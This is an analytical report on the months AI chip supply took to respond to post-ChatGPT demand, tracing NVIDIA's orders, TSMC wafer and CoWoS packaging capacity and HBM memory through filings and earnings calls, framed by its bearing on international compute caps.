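# How long AI chip supply took to respond to the demand that followed ChatGPT

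## What is being measured, and how an AI chip is made

AI chips are processors for the large, repetitive calculations that train and run AI models. The American company NVIDIA designs most of them, and its leading product in 2023 was the H100. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months technology companies, start-ups and governments wanted far more AI chips than chipmakers had planned to make. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), an analysis for the semiconductor newsletter SemiAnalysis, reported that by July 2023 the H100 had sold out until the first quarter of 2024, even though NVIDIA was working towards shipments of more than 400,000 a quarter. Supply did eventually increase, and this report measures how many months pass between a jump in demand for AI chips and the production of more of them.

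The answer also matters to people who design international limits on AI. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power used for AI training, on the chips held, or on the chips made. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban the largest training runs and track every new AI chip from the factory onwards. One clause would let the treaty's council limit annual chip production, so that no country could build up spare capacity and use it to race ahead soon after withdrawing. The value of this clause depends on how long factories take to raise output, because that delay is part of the warning other governments would have after a cap lapses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how warning time shrinks during a pause in AI development. In one illustrative run,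 a trailing country's time to catch up falls from 12 months to under 6 within two years. That run assumes that computing power doubles every six months, an assumption that evidence on chip supply can test. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the related worry that if a deal collapsed while the chip factories survived, a defecting country could "quickly rebuild" its computing power. The years after ChatGPT provide recent evidence of how quickly chip supply can grow.

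### From wafer to server

NVIDIA designs its chips and pays other firms to make, package, test and assemble them. It owns no chip factories. NVIDIA's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) describes this arrangement supplier by supplier.

An H100 begins at Fab 18, a plant in Tainan run by TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Machines there build circuits on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that yields many logic dies, the pieces that do the calculations. The H100's logic die is very large, with an area of 814 square millimetres and 80 billion transistors (NVIDIA, 2022). A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, could hold at most 86 of these dies even with no waste at the rim, and flaws reduce the number that work. The industry usually states capacity in wafers per month, so converting that figure into chips requires knowing the size of the die and the share of dies that work.

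The memory comes from other factories, run by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another (typically eight in 2023, above a controller die), with connections running vertically through the silicon. Most versions of the H100 used a generation called HBM3, and Patel and colleagues put SK Hynix's share of HBM3 at over 95 percent in mid-2023. The main version of the H100 carries five stacks of 16 gigabytes each. A sixth position holds a blank piece of silicon that only strengthens the package.

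TSMC then joins the logic and memory using a packaging process called CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). It places the logic die and the HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon about a tenth of a millimetre thick that carries the wiring between them. The interposer is then mounted on a substrate that connects the package to a circuit board. The interposer is hard to replace because each HBM stack exchanges data over a connection 1,024 bits wide, and a circuit board cannot carry wires that dense and short. Buyers also could not easily go to another packager. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 percent.

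NVIDIA's subcontractors for testing and assembly in the H100 period included Amkor, King Yuan Electronics and Siliconware Precision. NVIDIA checks and configures the chips it gets back, then ships them to contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, which build them into boards and servers.

### Why output follows the scarcest step

A finished H100 needs one good logic die, five good HBM stacks, one place on a packaging line and one on a test line. Leaving stocks aside, then:

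finished chips per month ≤ min(logic dies, HBM stacks ÷ 5, packaging capacity, test capacity)

As an invented example, suppose each chip needs one die and five HBM stacks. Each month, suppliers can deliver 100,000 dies and 400,000 stacks, TSMC can package 60,000 chips, and there is ample testing capacity. Output is 60,000 chips a month, and doubling the supply of dies would not increase it. Raising packaging capacity by half, to 90,000, would raise output only to 80,000, because there is only enough memory for that many chips. An analyst who measured packaging alone would report 50 percent growth when the supply of chips had grown by 33 percent.

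Logic dies were plentiful in 2023. Sales of PCs and smartphones were weak, and Patel and colleagues estimated that TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its capacity for N5, the process family that includes the H100's process. NVIDIA used some of the spare capacity by ordering wafers well before anyone could package them, and TSMC kept these, almost complete, in a store called a die bank. By contrast, most CoWoS packaging and HBM memory output already went into AI products, and according to the same analysts, AI demand had used up all the spare packaging and memory capacity by the end of the first quarter of 2023.

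The scarcest step changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data release from a research group that tracks AI computing, identifies packaging as the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM after that. It estimates that four designers (NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output when packaging was tightest, but only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025. A designer short of logic wafers could therefore outbid a smartphone company for them, but the four designers already used almost all the packaging, so increasing its supply required more capacity. Epoch AI's estimates begin in the first quarter of 2024, so they don't show whether packaging or memory was tighter in 2023. Patel and colleagues thought it was packaging.

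Shortages can also occur beyond the chip itself. NVIDIA warns in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that a shortage of any one component can delay sales, because some of its products are part of a complex data-centre project.

### Fuller use, added machines, new buildings

Capacity is how much the installed lines could produce per month, and output is how much they did produce. People often use "ramping up" for any increase in either, which covers three responses with very different delays.

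A manufacturer can raise output without adding capacity by using idle machines or switching machines from one product to another. TSMC did this for the H100's logic die. The delay is then roughly the cycle time, which is the weeks or months a wafer or package takes to pass through an existing line. A line running at 70 percent of capacity can raise its total output by at most 43 percent, although output of one product can grow much more if it displaces others.

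Once its lines are full, the manufacturer has to add machines. If it already has a building with clean-room space, it must wait out the tool lead time (the time from ordering a production machine to its delivery), installation, trial runs to show that the line makes good parts, and then one cycle time before the first extra product comes out. TSMC was in this position with packaging. In June 2023 it announced the opening of a plant at Zhunan, Taiwan, with room for perhaps a million wafers a year across several packaging processes and a larger area than all its other packaging plants combined. But the plant was mostly empty, and Patel and colleagues described it as clean-room space still far from having the machines to reach that volume.

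Some cases fall in between. TSMC also had idle lines for fan-out packaging, which is used mainly for smartphone chips but shares steps such as plating and grinding with CoWoS. It could switch some of those machines to AI chips. This would make fuller use of existing machines for the shared steps, but it would add no capacity for the steps that only CoWoS needs.

Where no clean-room space remains, the manufacturer must find a site and construct a building before most of the machines can go in. This is the slowest response. TSMC's Zhunan plant opened about six months after ChatGPT's release, but TSMC had already been preparing for growth in packaging before the release. AI demand probably came sooner than it had foreseen, and it could respond by filling the building faster. The growth of packaging in 2023 and 2024 is therefore fair evidence of how long it takes to equip an available building,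 but poor evidence of how long expansion takes when the manufacturer must construct one first.

### Start event, end event and baseline

A lag is the time from a stated starting event to a stated result, and it needs both dates. Without them, two people can get figures from the same record that seem to contradict each other.

One analyst might measure from early July 2023, by which time TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, had spoken of a customer asking for "a big increase" in packaging capacity. The endpoint could be NVIDIA's quarter from the end of October 2023 to 28 January 2024, when data-centre revenue was 409 percent higher than a year earlier. NVIDIA's *Q4FY24 CFO Commentary* (2024) attributes the rise to higher shipments of Hopper, the product family that includes the H100, and of networking equipment. The gap is four to seven months, so "supply took six months" is a fair description.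 That figure deserves some suspicion, though, because many of the chips NVIDIA shipped that quarter were probably ordered before the request Wei described. Another analyst might measure from ChatGPT's release until packaging stopped being the main constraint, which on Epoch AI's account happened during 2025, and get more than two years. Both answers are true, because demand kept growing while output multiplied, and the shortage outlasted the first large rise in shipments by a year or more.

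The measured response time depends on which event counts as "more chips". Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* assigns memory, packaging and logic to the quarter in which a designer consumed them, not the quarter in which the finished chip was sold. NVIDIA's revenue changes later, and the number of chips running in data centres changes later still.

The third thing to define is the baseline, meaning the supply that would have existed without the jump in demand. Some of the growth in 2023 would have happened anyway, because NVIDIA announced the H100 in the spring of 2022 and SK Hynix began producing HBM3 that June. NVIDIA's accounts allow a rough estimate of how much. Its data-centre revenue rose 41 percent in the year to January 2023, to $15.0 billion, and 217 percent in the following year, to about $47.5 billion. Another year of 41 percent growth would have brought it to about $21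 billion, which accounts for a little under a fifth of the $32.5 billion increase. The estimate is rough because revenue also depends on prices and the mix of products, and 41 percent is only one possible guess at the earlier trend.

The baseline should also include spare capacity. NVIDIA reported that in the year to January 2023 its supply had exceeded demand in several areas, and TSMC's N5 lines still had room for more work that summer. The jump in demand came during a slump in the rest of the chip market. If those lines had been full, NVIDIA would have had to outbid other customers for logic wafers or wait for new capacity, and the lag would probably have been longer.

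## Choosing when the clock starts

Analysts usually measure the response of AI chip supply from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. But before NVIDIA asked its suppliers for more, people had to take up the product, technology companies had to decide to build rivals, and NVIDIA had to judge that the new demand would last. Each firm in the supply chain therefore received its own demand signal, meaning the first evidence it had that buyers wanted far more AI chips than planned.

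Company documents show roughly when several of these signals arrived. NVIDIA's orders to its suppliers turned sharply upwards at some point between 29 January and 30 April 2023. TSMC's chief executive had received a request for much more packaging capacity by 20 April. On 24 May, NVIDIA published a sales forecast that gave outsiders their first clear measure of the jump. Starting the clock on that date instead of at ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 shortens any measured lag by almost six months.

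### NVIDIA's results of February 2023

NVIDIA entered the winter of 2022 with too much supply. Its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* reports a charge of $702 million for the three months to 30 October 2022, largely due to weaker data-centre demand in China. About half of the charge was for stock NVIDIA already held, and the other half was for goods it had agreed to buy but no longer expected to need.

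NVIDIA published its next results on 22 February 2023, 84 days after ChatGPT's release. According to its *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2023 Results*, data-centre revenue fell 6 percent from the previous quarter, to $3.62 billion. Charges for excess supply totalled $2.17 billion over the fiscal year, which ended on 29 January. NVIDIA forecast total revenue of $6.5 billion for the following quarter, up 7 percent.

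One reason to start the clock here is that these were NVIDIA's first results after the release, but the figures contain little sign of a jump. A forecast for the next three months depends on what a company can ship as well as on what customers want, so NVIDIA's managers may already have seen demand that they could not yet meet. They may also have been cautious, because the company had just written off $2 billion of excess supply and had a strong reason to wait for solid evidence before ordering more. That caution may explain some of the delay after ChatGPT.

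### TSMC's call of 20 April 2023

TSMC held its quarterly earnings call on 20 April 2023, 141 days after ChatGPT's release. Most of the call, transcribed in *Q1 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), was about a slump. Revenue had fallen 16 percent in dollar terms from the previous quarter, and customers still held too many unsold chips. Chief executive C. C. Wei now expected revenue for the year to fall by a low to mid-single-digit percentage. Finance chief Wendell Huang expected to spend $32 billion to $36 billion on plant and equipment in 2023 and said TSMC was tightening this budget where appropriate.

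Analysts asked about AI several times. Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs asked whether TSMC's long-term growth target of 15 to 20 percent a year already allowed for ChatGPT. Wei said it probably did in part, but that TSMC had not yet quantified the effect of large language models because it was too early to do so. He called the rise in AI-related demand "incremental". So far it had mainly helped customers reduce their surplus stock.

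Laura Chen of Citigroup then asked about advanced packaging, the group of processes that includes CoWoS. Wendell Huang expected packaging revenue to be lower in 2023 than in 2022 "because of customer demand". He expected its share of TSMC's revenue to go from about 7 percent in 2022 to between 6 and 7 percent in 2023. If total revenue fell by 3 percent and packaging's share were 6.5 percent, packaging revenue would fall by about a tenth.

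Chen followed up with a question about capacity. Wei said a customer had phoned "just recently in these 2 days" to request "a big increase on the back-end capacity, especially in the CoWoS". (Back-end work is done on chips after the wafer is finished.) He added, "We are still evaluating that."

The two answers can both be right. Wendell Huang's forecast covered all of TSMC's advanced packaging, including the fan-out lines, so weak smartphone sales could lower total packaging revenue even if the CoWoS lines were full, as Patel and colleagues believed. The forecast is therefore good evidence that TSMC had not planned for a surge in packaging in 2023, but it does little to show that CoWoS machines were idle.

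Wei did not name the customer. NVIDIA is the most likely candidate, because it designs most AI chips and told investors five weeks later that it was greatly increasing its supply. This may not have been the first request, since a customer's purchasing staff may well have asked TSMC's sales staff for more before anyone phoned Wei. The safest conclusion is that TSMC's chief executive knew about the demand by 20 April.

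The phone call was only a request, and TSMC did not decide to expand packaging until July, so about three months of the packaging lag passed before TSMC committed. Earlier in the earnings call, Sunny Lin of UBS had asked how quickly TSMC could bring in equipment if demand recovered. Wei replied that the company was working with its suppliers to stay flexible, but he gave no lead times.

### NVIDIA's results of 24 May 2023

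On 24 May, 175 days after ChatGPT's release, NVIDIA (2023) reported data-centre revenue of $4.28 billion for the quarter to 30 April, up 18 percent from the quarter before. It forecast a much larger rise in total revenue, to $11.00 billion in the quarter to 30 July, 53 percent more than the $7.19 billion it had just earned.

Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, attributed most of the expected growth to data centres. She said in the *Earnings Call Transcript* (2023) that demand for generative AI had extended NVIDIA's view of future data-centre sales by "a few quarters", and that the company had "procured substantially higher supply for the second half of the year". NVIDIA's fiscal year starts in late January, so the second half ran from 31 July 2023 to 28 January 2024.

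Kress's remark means that NVIDIA had placed large orders before 24 May, so that date is too late a starting point for measuring NVIDIA's own response. The next quarter's results also suggest this. Data-centre revenue rose 141 percent from the previous quarter to $10.32 billion, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*. The quarter ended on 30 July, only 67 days after the May call, which is almost certainly too little time to make new wafers, package the chips, test them and build them into servers. Most of the extra chips must already have been in stock or in production on 24 May, so a lag of about two months, measured from that date to 30 July, would understate how long supply took to respond.

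Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, explained on the May call that the company already had both Hopper chips and their predecessor, Ampere, in full production when ChatGPT appeared, and that it then had to buy much more supply for the second half of the year. NVIDIA also met some of the demand from inventory, which fell from $5.16 billion at the end of January to $4.32 billion at the end of July, while sales more than doubled.

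The May date would still suit a study of how investors or governments reacted, because it is the earliest of these dates on which someone without industry contacts could have seen the size of the jump in a published number.

### When NVIDIA placed its orders

NVIDIA's accounts record its response better than its executives' remarks do. Every quarter it discloses how much it has committed to spend on inventory and on suppliers' manufacturing capacity. These commitments fell from $9.22 billion at the end of July 2022 to $7.02 billion at the end of October and $4.92 billion on 29 January 2023. They then rose to $7.27 billion on 30 April, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*. They reached $11.15 billion on 30 July and, according to results NVIDIA filed in November 2023, $17.11 billion on 29 October.

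The balance alone understates the change, because it falls whenever suppliers deliver. A company that orders $3 billion of goods and receives $3 billion in the same quarter reports no change at all. To estimate the orders, one has to add the deliveries back. Whatever NVIDIA received, it either sold, in which case the cost appears in its cost of revenue, or kept, in which case its inventory grew. So, roughly:

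deliveries ≈ cost of revenue + change in inventory

net new orders ≈ change in commitments + deliveries

In the quarter to 30 April 2023, for example, the cost of revenue was $2.54 billion and inventory fell by $0.55 billion, which gives deliveries of about $2.0 billion. Commitments rose by $2.35 billion, so NVIDIA must have placed about $4.3 billion of orders, net of cancellations. The same calculation for the surrounding quarters gives the following, in billions of dollars:

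| Quarter ending | Commitments at the end | Estimated deliveries | Estimated net new orders | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2022 | 7.02 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 3.83 |
| 29 January 2023 | 4.92 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 3.62 |
| 30 April 2023 | 7.27 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.28 |
| 30 July 2023 | 11.15 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 10.32 |
| 29 October 2023 | 17.11 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 14.51 |

By these estimates, NVIDIA's orders rose about fivefold between the quarter that ended in January and the one that ended in April. The estimates could be off by several hundred million dollars, because the cost of revenue includes items other than deliveries, such as charges for goods that NVIDIA never took. An error of that size matters for the two smallest entries, but it could not explain a jump from about $1 billion to more than $4 billion.

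NVIDIA's orders therefore began to rise between 60 and 151 days after ChatGPT's release. This fits Kress's statement that the company had already secured supply for the second half. It also fits the payment schedule in the quarterly report for April, which lists $10.5 billion of purchase commitments of all kinds, including cloud services, with $6.7 billion due before the end of January 2024. TSMC was still considering the request for more CoWoS capacity ten days before the quarter closed, so the April total probably includes little of that expansion. Most of the early increase was probably for wafers, memory, other components and packaging that suppliers could already provide.

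The commitments can date the orders only roughly, for several reasons. They cover all of NVIDIA's products, including gaming chips, and NVIDIA did not attribute their growth mainly to data centres until July. The label also changed, from "long-term supply obligations" in January to "long-term supply and capacity obligations" in April, so a wider definition may account for some of the first increase. NVIDIA also lets its contract manufacturers buy components on its behalf under agreements that NVIDIA can often cancel or reschedule before it places a firm order. An informal request could therefore come weeks before it appears in the accounts, or it could appear there and later be reduced.

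The climb paused at the end of 2023. On NVIDIA's call about the quarter to 28 January 2024, Timothy Arcuri of UBS observed that inventory, purchase commitments and prepaid supply together were "down a touch" (they had totaled $25.6 billion in October) and that lead times for NVIDIA's products had shortened considerably. NVIDIA still had to place many billions of dollars of new orders each quarter to keep the total level, because deliveries had grown so large. Sales also kept rising through 2024. NVIDIA (2024) reported revenue of $30.0 billion for the quarter to 28 July, up from $18.1 billion in the quarter to October 2023.

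### Whether the surge began before ChatGPT

Any single start date is open to objection, because demand for AI chips had been growing for years before ChatGPT's release and NVIDIA had ordered H100s well before then. In the quarter to 1 May 2022, NVIDIA's data-centre revenue grew 83 percent from a year earlier, sales to large cloud companies more than doubled, and the company told analysts that customers "remain supply constrained". It began shipping the H100 in the quarter to 30 October 2022, so it must have ordered the wafers earlier.

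Growth slowed during 2022, though. Quarterly data-centre revenue was $3.75 billion in that spring quarter, then $3.81 billion, $3.83 billion and $3.62 billion in the next three. By January 2023, year-on-year growth had slowed to 11 percent. NVIDIA was also letting its purchase commitments run down and writing off goods it had agreed to buy, which it would hardly have done if it had foreseen the demand of 2023.

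In the autumn of 2022 the US government restricted exports of NVIDIA's best chips to China, and NVIDIA blamed weak Chinese demand for much of its excess supply, so demand elsewhere was probably healthier than the totals suggest. NVIDIA said in November 2022 that the leading US cloud companies were the main source of its growth over the year. That steady growth belongs in the baseline and doesn't explain why NVIDIA's orders multiplied within a single quarter.

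The point about earlier H100 orders has more force, because it affects which chips count as a response. Suppose that NVIDIA had placed no orders at all after 29 January 2023. It could still have received up to $4.9 billion of goods under its existing commitments. Estimated deliveries over the next six months came to about $5.8 billion, so orders from before the turn could have covered most of what NVIDIA received up to the end of July. They could not have covered the next quarter too. Deliveries over the full nine months to 29 October came to about $10.9 billion, and NVIDIA must have ordered roughly half of that, or more, after 29 January. (It had also prepaid for $3.45 billion of supply, but that balance was slightly higher in October than in January, so it probably contributed little on balance.)

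These sums are in dollars and combine chips with cheaper parts that suppliers can deliver quickly, so they can't show exactly when the first newly ordered H100 reached a customer. They suggest that the jump in sales in the quarter to July 2023 came mostly from supply that NVIDIA had ordered before it knew how much it would need. The quarter to October is the first in which new orders must have made up a large part of deliveries. A lag that ends in July therefore measures how much spare supply NVIDIA happened to have, which might not be available another time.

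### How much each start date changes the result

The table below measures from each candidate date to the same end point, 28 January 2024, which is only for illustration.

| Start | Event | Days after ChatGPT | Months to 28 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT's release | 0 | 13.9 |
| 29 January to 30 April 2023 | NVIDIA's orders turn upwards | 60 to 151 | 9.0 to 12.0 |
| 22 February 2023 | NVIDIA's first results after the release | 84 | 11.2 |
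| 20 April 2023 | TSMC discloses the request for more CoWoS | 141 | 9.3 |
| 24 May 2023 | NVIDIA forecasts $11 billion of revenue | 175 | 8.2 |

ChatGPT's release is the best starting point for measuring the total delay between an unexpected event and more chips. Its date is certain, and starting there covers the whole response, including the months people spent working out what the release meant. Those months are part of the delay when nobody sees the demand coming.

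A measure of how quickly the factories themselves responded should start when each firm learned that it needed to produce more. For TSMC's packaging, that was 20 April 2023, which splits the 13.9 months in the first row into 4.6 months before the request became known and 9.3 months after. For NVIDIA's purchasing, the better starting point is when its purchase commitments turned upward, although the accounts only place that within a three-month window. Neither date suits SK Hynix or the makers of packaging machines. Each would have learned of the need at a different time, probably after NVIDIA or TSMC had decided to buy from it.

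The months before the request are the least likely to repeat. Suppliers had no warning of ChatGPT and were in a slump when it appeared. If a compute cap ended on a date known in advance, chip designers could place their orders beforehand, so using the full 13.9 months would overestimate the delay. A sudden collapse of the cap would be closer to what happened in 2022, although suppliers would probably recognise the demand sooner the second time.

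The choice of start date matters most for the quickest responses. Moving the start from ChatGPT's release to 24 May shortens any lag by 5.7 months, which is about 40 percent of a 14-month lag but only 16 percent of a three-year one. An analyst estimating how soon existing lines could produce more chips therefore has to settle the start date first. For a new factory, the uncertainty about construction time will usually be larger than the uncertainty about the start date.

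## Output gained from lines that already existed

NVIDIA's data-centre revenue quadrupled between the quarters ending in January and October 2023. TSMC decided to expand CoWoS packaging only in July, so new packaging machines could not have contributed much to that rise, and most of the extra chips had to come from existing lines.

Chipmakers usually respond to higher demand first by running existing lines closer to full capacity, because a new factory takes 18 to 24 months to build on average, according to *Increasing Chip Production* (2022), a briefing from the American industry's trade association, SIA. But this requires idle capacity, and there was almost none until late 2022. TSMC had run at 100 percent of capacity since the start of the Covid boom, according to *TSMC's Heroic Assumption* (Patel and Wong, 2023). The paper dates the first signs of weakness to the fourth quarter of 2022,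 when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Idle wafer lines

TSMC doesn't publish utilisation (the share of capacity in use) for each process, but its profits reflect the slump. Gross margin fell by 5.9 percentage points in the first quarter of 2023 and by another 2.2 in the second, and TSMC named lower utilisation as a main cause both times. Patel and Wong estimated that TSMC's quarterly wafer shipments had dropped from nearly 4 million to 3.2 million.

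In July, in TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), C. C. Wei said TSMC had no problem meeting AI demand for the "front-end part", meaning the wafers themselves, but CoWoS capacity was very tight. AI processors for servers accounted for about 6 percent of revenue, too little to offset weak sales of everything else, and TSMC now expected its revenue for the year to fall by about 10 percent.

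Estimates of how much N5 capacity was idle differ widely. In April, Patel and Wong put utilisation at around 88 percent for N5 and below 70 percent and falling for the older 7-nanometre lines. By July, Patel and colleagues put N5 below 70 percent as well. TechNode's *TSMC dramatically ups its capacity utilization for 5nm and 7nm processes* (2023), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that NVIDIA's orders raised N5 utilisation from 50 percent to between 70 and 80 percent by June. The Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES had already reported in May that the N5 lines were almost full.

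The disagreement matters less than it seems because AI chips needed few wafers. NVIDIA was working towards 400,000 H100s a quarter. About 60 H100 logic dies fit on a wafer, according to *AI GPU production to be constrained till end of 2024*, an article reposted on a hardware forum. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* methodology puts the share of working dies on advanced wafers at 50 to 85 percent, so each wafer yields 30 to 51 working dies. NVIDIA therefore needed roughly 8,000 to 13,000 wafers a quarter.

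TSMC was making far more N5-family wafers than the H100 target required. The N5 family brought in 30 percent of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2023, or at most $4.7 billion, since total revenue was $15.7 billion. At Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 a wafer, that is about 270,000 wafers, of which the H100 target would have taken 3 to 5 percent. Even if the lines were running at 88 percent of capacity, the idle part could have produced another 37,000 wafers a quarter, almost three times the most NVIDIA would have needed.

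The same arithmetic casts doubt on the account TechNode relayed. A rise of 20 percentage points in N5 utilisation would yield around 70,000 extra wafers a quarter, enough for at least 2 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, Jensen Huang has said that NVIDIA had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. If utilisation did rise that much, most of the extra wafers must have been for other products.

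DIGITIMES's reports are more useful for dating the change. In February 2023, *TSMC sees 5/4nm capacity utilization pick up* (Chen and Shen) described an influx of short-notice orders, mainly for AI chips and server processors. In March, *TSMC sees Nvidia step up pace of orders* (Chen) identified the chips as the H100, its predecessor the A100, and the A800, a version of the A100 for China. *Nvidia sees AI GPU orders ramp up* (Chen and Strom) reported that by May TSMC was starting more wafers as a result. All three reports rely on unnamed industry sources. They are consistent with the period in which NVIDIA's purchase commitments began to rise, and they suggest that the rise began early in that period.

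### From wafer start to sale

Even an idle factory takes months to fill an order. According to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated, a wafer returns to the same kinds of machine many times as its circuits are built up in layers, and it spends most of that time waiting in queues. In a 2021 post that EMSNow republished, SIA said an average wafer takes about 12 weeks to make, and one made with an advanced process takes 14 to 20 weeks. The H100 is made with an advanced process.

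The finished wafer is then tested and diced, which means a saw cuts it into separate dies. Epoch AI assumes this takes one to four weeks. It assumes about eight more weeks, with a range of six to ten, from the start of CoWoS packaging until the chip has passed final tests and been sold. Overall, it assumes 10 weeks from finished wafer to sale, with a range of 8 to 14, though the FAQ for the same dataset, *AI Chip Components*, gives 12 weeks.

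Neither figure is the time needed to make an AI chip. Epoch AI starts its clock when the wafer is finished, because it estimates the supply of wafers from TSMC's revenue, which counts completed ones. Anyone who takes 10 weeks as the full production time leaves out the longest step. The full calculation is:

time from wafer start to sale = wafer processing + time from finished wafer to sale

Suppose NVIDIA places an order on 6 March 2023, TSMC starts the wafers that day, and memory and a packaging slot are available as soon as the dies are ready. The table combines SIA's range for advanced processes with Epoch AI's range for the later steps.

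| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 14 weeks | 17 weeks | 20 weeks |
| Finished wafer to sale | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Total | 22 weeks | 27 weeks | 34 weeks |
| Wafer finished | 12 June | 3 July | 24 July |
| Chip sold | 7 August | 11 September | 30 October |

In the middle case, the dies enter packaging on 17 July, after two weeks of testing and dicing. Using the FAQ's 12 weeks instead of 10 moves the sale to 25 September.

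Other evidence points to the lower half of this range. *Nvidia Reportedly Asks TSMC to Rush Lucrative GPU Orders* (Tom's Hardware, September 2022) cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of five to six months from order to delivery for the A100 and H100. SIA's post gives a maximum of 26 weeks for chips in general, including six for packaging and testing, and the components trade body ECIA gives four to eight weeks for those last steps. SIA was writing during a shortage, when queues for machines were long, so wafers probably moved faster on the half-idle lines of early 2023.

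These times support the evidence from NVIDIA's accounts that the jump in sales in the quarter ending 30 July 2023 came mostly from earlier orders. At the middle pace, TSMC had to start the last of that quarter's wafers by 22 January, before NVIDIA's orders began to climb. At the fast pace, the deadline was 26 February. TSMC would have had to rush any wafers started after that for the chips to be sold in the quarter.

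According to the news site TechPowerUp, NVIDIA tried to cut its orders for 5-nanometre wafers in 2022 as demand from gamers and cryptocurrency miners fell. That October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Shifts RTX 4090 Production Over to H100 Hopper GPUs* reported that NVIDIA was said to be moving capacity from the RTX 4090, a gaming chip, to the H100, an AI chip. TSMC makes both on the same lines, so NVIDIA could get more H100s by making fewer RTX 4090s, without asking for a larger allocation. Both reports predate ChatGPT, and neither gives volumes. If they are right, the weak gaming market left NVIDIA with capacity to make AI chips before it knew how many it would need.

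### Rushed wafers and existing stock

TSMC will move a customer's wafers to the front of each queue for a higher price, which the industry calls a "super hot run". Tom's Hardware relayed the claim that this would cut the delivery time for A100s and H100s from five or six months to two or three. NVIDIA wanted at the time to supply Chinese customers before American export restrictions took full effect. DIGITIMES reported more super hot runs for NVIDIA in May 2023. In December, TrendForce's *TSMC to Expedite Production of NVIDIA’s Specialized Chips for China* (2023) described another set, with deliveries due from the first quarter of 2024.

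At that speed, chips ordered in late April 2023 could have reached customers by July, so rushed wafers may explain part of the early jump in sales. But rushing brings output forward without raising the rate of production. Suppose TSMC starts 3,000 wafers a month for a customer and cuts their delivery time from five and a half months to two and a half. The customer receives three months' worth of wafers, or 9,000, early. After that it gets 3,000 a month, as before. Nobody has published how many of NVIDIA's wafers TSMC rushed, so the size of this one-off gain is unknown. Rushed wafers were also of little use unless packaging was available when the dies arrived.

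Stocks also added to supply, but only to a limited extent according to NVIDIA's accounts. Its inventory fell between the end of January and the end of July 2023 by only about an eighth of the cost of everything it sold in those six months, which was an estimated $6.6 billion. The inventory total also includes gaming products, parts and unfinished chips, so the stock of AI chips could have fallen by more than the total or even risen.

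TSMC's die bank of almost complete wafers was a different and potentially more useful kind of stock. A die taken from it on 6 March could have skipped wafer processing and reached a customer in mid-May. Public sources don't give the size of the die bank at the start of 2023. Its dies still needed packaging slots, so the bank could shorten the wait for chips but not raise output above the capacity of the CoWoS lines.

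### The change from A100 to H100

Revenue overstates the growth in the number of chips, because NVIDIA was replacing the A100 with the more expensive H100. Epoch AI estimates that A100s sold for $10,000 to $15,000 each in 2022 and 2023, and H100s for $27,000 to $35,000. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and the H100 about 990 trillion, so an A100 counts as roughly 0.32 H100-equivalents on this measure. Because the two logic dies are almost the same size, NVIDIA could get roughly three times as much computing power from a wafer by making H100s instead of A100s, although the H100 uses N5-family wafers and the A100 uses 7-nanometre ones.

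Epoch AI puts NVIDIA's revenue from computing products, excluding networking, at $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 and $38.9 billion in the following year. NVIDIA doesn't publish the split between chips, but its statements support a rough estimate. The A100 dominated until late 2022, H100 revenue was well ahead of A100 revenue by the quarter to January 2023, and by that September the A100 was near the end of its product life. The table assumes prices of $12,000 for A100s and $30,000 for H100s, and groups the versions for China with the chips they are based on.

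| Period | Computing revenue | Assumed H100 share of revenue | Estimated chips | Estimated H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2023 | $11.3 billion | 20% | 830,000 | 320,000 |
| Year to January 2024 | $38.9 billion | 85% | 1,590,000 | 1,260,000 |
| Quarter to January 2023 | $2.7 billion | 67% | 135,000 | 84,000 |
| Quarter to October 2023 | $11.9 billion | 90% | 456,000 | 389,000 |

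(The quarterly revenues apply each full year's ratio of computing to data-centre revenue.)

Between the two years, the number of chips roughly doubled while the computing power sold rose about fourfold, so the new design contributed as much as the extra chips did. Changing the second year's H100 share to 75 or 95 percent gives 1.7 to 2.2 times as many chips, so the finding doesn't depend on the exact split.

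Between the two quarters, the number of chips more than tripled, while computing power per chip rose by only about 40 percent because the H100 had already overtaken the A100 in revenue by January 2023. The share of growth credited to the H100 is therefore about a fifth when measured from January 2023, compared with about half when measured from 2022. The chip counts also depend on price estimates, and Epoch AI is least sure of the H100's price in 2023, when the chip was scarce. If the price was higher than $30,000, NVIDIA sold fewer chips than the table shows.

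Little of this gain was a response to ChatGPT. NVIDIA had the H100 in full production by September 2022, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA* (2022). The surge in demand may have sped up the changeover, but NVIDIA could switch in 2023 only because it had already designed the new chip, which takes years. A supplier that has just finished such a changeover cannot get a similar gain.

### How far the packaging lines could stretch

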